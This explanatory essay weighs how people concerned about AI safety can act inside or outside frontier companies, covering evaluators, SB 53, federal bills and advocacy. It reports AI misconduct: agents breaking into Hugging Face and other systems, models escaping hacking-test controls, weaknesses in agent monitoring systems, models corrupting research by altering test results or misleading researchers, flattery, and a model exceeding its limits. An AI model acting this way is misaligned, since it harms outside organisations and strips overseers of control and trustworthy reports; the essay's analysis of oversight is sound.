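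If the two answers have the same score, the chance is 50 percent. If A scores one point higher, it is about 73 percent.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues used human feedback to further train versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The models trained with feedback also invented fewer facts and, when asked to be respectful, wrote less toxic text. The extra training for the largest model took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

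The same training taught the model to do what people asked, which made it both better behaved and more useful. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, which brought the company millions of customers and drew far more money into AI. Later, companies applied reinforcement learning to mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and produced much more capable models.

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, defended it in 2023. He argued that companies would have found a similar method anyway, because they wanted to sell their models. He also argued that if safety researchers had avoided it, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then had to adjust more suddenly. And he thought researchers needed to try simple methods before they could work on harder problems. His first argument is another appeal to replaceability, and it is plausible here because commercial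 demand was strong. But it doesn't show that companies would have found a method as quickly, and even a year's difference could matter to someone who thinks safety research is short of time.

RLHF also has a safety flaw that more commercial success won't fix. It rewards answers that people like, and people like flattery and confident mistakes. The flattering version of GPT-4o was an extreme case.

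### Whether safety tests measure safety

Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether improvements on safety tests merely reflect improvements in capability. They combined dozens of language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score for each model. For this they used the first principal component, which is the combination of test scores that best captures the differences between models. They then checked how closely results on each safety test followed the capability score.

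Scores on many safety tests closely followed models' general capability. More capable models did better on TruthfulQA, which is supposed to measure whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and on tests of moral knowledge. A company could therefore train a larger model, point to its higher scores, and claim progress on safety. On other safety tests, more capable models did not reliably do better, or did worse. For example, they were not reliably harder to trick into breaking their rules, and they knew more that would help someone build a weapon.

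The study can help a researcher choose what to work on. If a problem shrinks whenever models become more capable, the company will probably solve it without her, so her work on it would make little difference. She is likely to add more by working on problems that greater capability doesn't solve. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, got better at completing tasks but worse at staying within its limits. The study doesn't show that safety research speeds up capabilities, since two scores can rise together because both depend on the size of the model. It also doesn't show that the tests that follow capability measure nothing important, as honest and accurate answers are worth having whatever produces them.

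80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research reduces risk on balance, even when it also speeds up the field, but says people disagree sharply about which research reduces risk.

### When AI does the safety research

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a study in which AI systems, working as researchers, mitigated ten alignment failures. If models can do this routinely, an additional human researcher makes less difference to how many failures a company can fix, because the company could get more safety research by giving its models more computing power. An employee who secured a larger share of the company's computing power for safety might then achieve more than one who ran good experiments, though the Superalignment team's experience suggests that securing it is difficult.

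Besides repairing a fault, somebody has to notice it, decide that it matters, and check that it is gone and hasn't just stopped showing up in the test. Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which OpenAI lists ways its models could corrupt research that later decisions depend on, such as changing test results or giving researchers misleading accounts of experiments. The corrupted work could look ordinary and do no immediate harm. A company that uses AI to make AI safe therefore needs people who can tell when the AI is wrong or dishonest, and few people may be good enough to do this.

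Human safety staff can also refuse to approve a release, complain to the board or resign. A company can train its AI models not to object, and it can run as many copies of them as it likes. If it replaced most of its safety staff with models, it might fix more faults but make worse decisions about what to release, because fewer people could object.

### The company founded by people who left

Anthropic is the largest test of whether safety-minded people can improve AI by building it. Seven employees left OpenAI to found the company in 2021, after disagreements about safety. Several had already contributed to the AI race by helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3.

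Amodei argues that a careful company makes its rivals more careful, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In his November essay, he claims that this strategy could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world without Anthropic. He admits that leading the field gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds the field up. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead.

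Mowshowitz argues that this admission weakens Amodei's case, because Anthropic has less reason to be first if it can set an example from second place. He also thinks the standard Anthropic sets is far too low for superintelligence, so competitors that copied it would still be unsafe. This second objection is more serious, because Amodei's strategy could work exactly as he describes and still not be enough.

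Zarkesh published his letter on 26 November 2026 and updated it on 1 December. He had joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and rose to lead a research infrastructure team. He writes that the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, and then planned to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward. Over time, he says, it came to see it as desirable to advance towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

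In his view, Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race by advancing the frontier and pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improvement. It also helped Chinese developers, who could train their models on the answers of stronger ones, a method called distillation. He thinks the company's hostile view of its competitors and of China has made cooperation harder. Anthropic justifies its speed by saying that others can't be trusted to lead, and this justification would weaken if it thought better of them.

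Zarkesh is a credible witness to how people at Anthropic thought. He praises the company's safety research, its work on regulation and its recent delay, and he believes its leaders are sincere. Marks, who still works there, describes the same belief about less responsible rivals. But their accounts don't show that the belief is false. OpenAI's failure to contain its agents gave Anthropic's staff some reason to distrust OpenAI, though Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' computers too.

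Zarkesh also could not see how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic. OpenAI clearly feels the competition. According to Bloomberg, it promoted GPT-6.2 Astra partly by claiming that the model beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. But without Anthropic, OpenAI would still have had to compete with Google, and Anthropic's founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made it faster, more careful or both. Harsher critics think the founders sped up AI so much, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, that nothing they did for safety could make up for it. That conclusion holds only if others would not soon have scaled up language models themselves.

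Zarkesh's argument leads to a prediction that outsiders can check. Any agreement to slow down will suit some companies better than others, and he expects Anthropic to find it hard to support one that would make it lose its position. He sees OpenAI's recent decision to publish how well its models predict text, a closely guarded measure of progress, as a step towards such an agreement, though he acknowledges that OpenAI may have chosen a measure that favours it. He will have been too pessimistic about his former colleagues if Anthropic accepts a limit that lets a rival overtake it, but outsiders will have more reason to believe him if it rejects every proposal, even if its reasons seem good each time.

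## Work from outside in evaluation, government, policy and campaigning

Someone who leaves an AI company, or never joins one, can still test its models, help write the rules it works under, or persuade voters to demand stricter rules. None of this adds to the company's capabilities work. But outsiders need the company's permission or a legal right to see much of what they want to change.

### What outside testers found

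Independent evaluators look for faults in a company's models and safeguards. The company may fix what they find, and if the evaluators publish their findings, customers and governments can press for further changes. METR is the best-known evaluator. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it described its early work for OpenAI and Anthropic as informal. Its predecessor tested an early version of GPT-4 and warned that to judge the model reliably, evaluators would need to test the final version and be free to train it further.

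By 2026 companies were letting evaluators see much more. In March, according to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. That summer a researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks doing similar work at OpenAI. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they too found weaknesses, and that OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting the safeguards it was using. These fixes are probably the clearest effect evaluators had on a company's conduct in 2026, though the evaluators had not checked them.

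Four companies took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which concluded that the agents that companies were using internally plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. A few months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI then allowed METR a limited inquiry into the break-in. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and OpenAI published its own account the same day. Hindustan Times reports that METR's findings shocked Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic days later. If those findings helped him decide to leave, METR also deserves some credit for the arguments his resignation set off inside the companies.

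The UK AI Security Institute tests models too, often before release. In 2025 OpenAI credited it with more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT from helping someone make a biological weapon, and said that some had led to fixes.

There is no good public evidence that METR or the UK institute stopped or delayed a release in 2026. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it cited its own tests. Evaluators who depend on a company's permission may also be unable to speak freely. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its June report on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before publication. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI asked for changes.

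Outside testing can also go wrong. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during hacking tests run by two outside partners. The partners noticed this, but their controls had been too weak to prevent it, given what the models could do.

### How evaluators got inside the companies

METR spent three weeks at Anthropic in March in an early trial of embedded evaluation, before the summer's incidents made companies more willing to accept the idea. After Dario Amodei promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and the White House accord also called for outside assessment.

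The companies and evaluators then argued about who would control the results. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, says both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open in the later talks. On 14 October METR publicly proposed its own terms, including private interviews with staff, and the next day Anthropic announced a deal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and report their conclusions.

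OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's terms for Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, are the easiest to compare with Anthropic's terms for METR.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
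| Access | Company hardware, offices and internal systems, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Talking to staff | Staff should share information, except in the restricted categories | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone who isn't pre-approved |
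| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings on risks, incidents and practices, but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Disputes | METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it hides | Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. METR and Redwood had worse terms at OpenAI in the summer. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, could publish only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

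Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the programme falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He thinks Goodfire's part looks like ordinary contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the evaluators can read employees' internal Slack messages. OpenAI answers that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

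The rule on conversations may matter most to a worried employee. An OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list can't discuss her concerns with Apollo in confidence, because Apollo would have to involve the company first. Under Anthropic's rules, METR can't see model architectures, which the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October thought were the source of a new danger. METR could still notice that a model's written reasoning had become harder to follow, but it might not learn why.

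Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and either company could end the arrangement. A law requiring outside evaluation would remove that power, but California considered one and dropped it.

### Former company staff in government

Jade Leung, a former OpenAI employee, now works in government at the UK institute. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's early work on human feedback, became head of AI safety at the institute's American counterpart in 2024. Governments need such people because a regulator who has never trained a large model may not know which questions a company would prefer not to answer.

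The fixes OpenAI made in 2025 are the best evidence that a public body with technical staff can change a company's conduct. They don't show how much Leung contributed, or whether another capable official would have done as well. The institute also relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily, so it has no power to stop a release, however good its tests are.

### What SB 53 gained and lost

Legislation can remove the need for a company's consent, but a bill may lose its strongest provisions before it passes. California's SB 53 began as a response to the defeat of SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. SB 1047 would have created a state board for frontier models, required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model, and banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

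Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He argued that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored where a model was used. But he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he asked a group of academics and policy experts to propose something else. Wiener's SB 53 put some of their recommendations into law in 2025.

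*SB 53* (2025), an analysis that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators two days before that year's session ended, describes the new bill as much narrower than the old one and lists what its supporters had given up.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 before the late amendments | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | Developers could not release them | No ban | No ban |
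| Outside audits | Required | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Main duties apply to | Models costing over $100 million to train | Developers with revenue over $100 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Highest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat offence | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risks from models used inside the company | Safety records public, with redactions | Assessments public | Confidential summaries go to the state |

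SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $100 million if a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million.

After another late amendment, companies must report some types of incident only if they cause actual harm. A loss of control now counts only if it kills or injures someone. OpenAI therefore may not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under SB 53, although it was the kind of event that supporters of the law feared. The company would have had to report it if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its monitoring and this had materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

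Supporters still gained a good deal, because California previously had none of SB 53's rules on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowing at frontier companies. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, including Encode Justice, which young activists founded. Anthropic also supported it. Newsom had already said he wanted a law, so a weaker one might have passed without the advocates. But he hadn't written a bill, and they had one ready when the experts published their report.

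In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general calling the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". If the state relies on SB 53, the case will help show what a transparency law can do after something has gone wrong.

### The federal bills

New York and Illinois have passed frontier safety laws too, but Congress could override all three. In June 2026 a House Republican and a House Democrat released a draft that would block state laws on how developers build AI models for three years, unless Congress extended the block. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that federal rules would override the state frontier laws.

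This could leave supporters of regulation better or worse off. The FRONTIER Act, the part of the package that deals with catastrophic risk, would make developers submit to independent review, a requirement that California's legislators dropped. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But if Congress overrode the state laws and then passed weak federal rules, or none, advocates would lose what they had won in California. Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic author, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, Lau and colleagues report. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes.

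Wiener won a seat in the House in November and wants federal standards that independent bodies verify, with fines for companies that break them. He will have allies in a new caucus on AI safety and innovation, which more than two dozen members from both parties have joined.

They will also face President Trump, who has refused to slow AI development. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so even if united, they would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Most bills also need 60 votes to get through the Senate. A strict law is therefore unlikely before 2029 unless Trump changes his mind or many Republicans break with him.

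### Public research and *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo has tried to change what politicians and the public expect from AI. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027* through his AI Futures Project. In this month-by-month story, an AI company uses its own models to speed up AI research until nobody can keep up with them. In one ending the race continues until AI kills everyone, and in the other the developers slow down in time to keep control.

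Vice-President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it, and the legislative analysis of SB 53 cites it in a footnote about how soon human-level AI might arrive. Neither shows that it changed a decision, and no clause of the law can be traced to it. When an interviewer asked Vance about pausing AI development, he worried that China would carry on, and the administration has opposed a slowdown ever since.

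The strongest doubt about *AI 2027* is about its dates. Critics attacked the forecasting models behind them, and by late 2025 Kokotajlo had pushed his own estimates back by a few years. *AI 2027* presented its story as one plausible course of events, but a report with a year in its title may lose influence if the events it describes don't happen by then, even if the danger is only delayed. Some readers may also take a vivid story about a race with China as a reason to develop AI faster.

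### Protests, data centres and the midterms

Protesters pressure companies directly. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office to demand that it stop developing advanced AI, but the company continued. Mowshowitz listed another protest at Anthropic in November 2026. Neither protest has had a known effect on what the company builds.

Campaigns against data centres have done much better. In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict the centres, and the industry lost all but one, according to a count in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Other trackers give different totals. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from the Republicans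 had campaigned on hard-line policies against data centres. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) adds that well-funded groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

Exit polls suggest that AI and data centres, taken together, were one of the main issues of the election. In NBC's, 23 percent of voters called them crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor. The pollsters didn't ask about the two separately, so a voter worried about her electricity bill and one worried about extinction could give the same answer.

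Other evidence suggests that the first kind of voter was much more common. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 76 percent would oppose a new data centre in their own community, and that the economy, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher among voters' concerns. It quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group and has reason to claim the result for his cause. He said data centres stood for people's fears about losing their jobs, rising energy prices and the power of big technology companies, but didn't mention losing control of AI.

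The two concerns overlap. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most voters think AI does more harm than good, and that these voters tend to oppose data centres near them. The poll doesn't show which harms they have in mind. A politician who wants to regulate AI for safety can now expect a sympathetic audience, but she could also satisfy many of these voters by making data centres pay more for electricity.

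Opposition to data centres might still affect AI development more than a safety law would. Training and running frontier models takes enormous amounts of electricity, and one research firm expects about a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due by 2030 to be in Texas, where the incoming governor has promised to halt construction. If she does, companies may have less computing power than they planned for, or they may build in another state or abroad. A shortage of computing power would slow careful and careless companies alike, and it would not make any model safer.

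### What a donation can buy

Someone who can't or won't do this work can pay others to do it. Such work in AI now attracts large sums. METR, for example, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

Suppose a researcher earns $500,000 a year and donates $100,000, and an outside evaluator costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads. Her donation funds 40 percent of one evaluator. If she could do that job as well as the person she funds, she would contribute more by doing it herself. If she earns the money through capabilities work, she is also speeding up the technology the evaluator is trying to make safe, although someone else might do that work if she left. Donating makes more sense for people whose skills aren't useful in evaluation, or whose jobs don't advance AI.

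Shares can be worth far more than a salary. A gift of $2 million, roughly what Kokotajlo risked losing at OpenAI, would pay for eight years of an evaluator's work. Coxon has pledged to donate his equity, presumably what he still holds in OpenAI. Such a pledge also counters the suspicion that a critic will profit if the company he warns about succeeds.

Donated shares can create a conflict of interest, though. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess. An organisation that accepted OpenAI shares would need to sell them before testing OpenAI's models, because keeping them would give it a financial reason to report good results.

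Money for AI safety may soon be easier to find than people to do the work. Anthropic went public in November 2026, which should eventually let its staff sell their shares, and Amodei has written that all its co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. If even a small part of that money went to AI safety, another $100,000 donation would matter less than it does today.

### How many people do this work

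In September 2025 the researcher Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, roughly 600 of them in technical research and the rest in areas such as policy and advocacy. The total depends on who is counted, and the field has probably grown since. Even so, the more than 100 employees whose transfer Anthropic announced in November would equal nearly a tenth of McAleese's total.

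Embedded evaluation could need many more people. Anthropic and OpenAI have each admitted at least one team of six. If five companies each hosted three teams of that size, the teams would need 90 evaluators, equal to 15 percent of the number of technical researchers McAleese counted. The evaluators would have to know how frontier models are trained, and many people who know enough already work for the companies. They would also have to be willing to work for much less than a frontier company pays.

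A former insider is especially valuable to an evaluator. She knows which records a company keeps, which tests its staff distrust and how a team might meet a requirement on paper without changing anything. In government, she can warn colleagues which definitions a company could exploit. In public debate, she is credible because she has firsthand knowledge that others lack. Her confidentiality agreements still limit what she can say, and if she kept her shares, she may have to sell them before she can evaluate her old employer.

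80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells people at frontier companies that their rare expertise and influence may disappear soon. Some of what they know does date quickly, though 80,000 Hours also has a reason to stress urgency because it wants them to act. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and a successor in November, so a researcher who left in June might already be wrong about how its newest models behave. Her knowledge of how executives make decisions and respond to bad news should last longer, at least until those executives leave. Kokotajlo published *AI 2027* a year after leaving OpenAI, and it depended more on how companies behave in a race than on the details of any one model. An objector who wants to test models should probably move within months, while one who wants to write laws can take longer.
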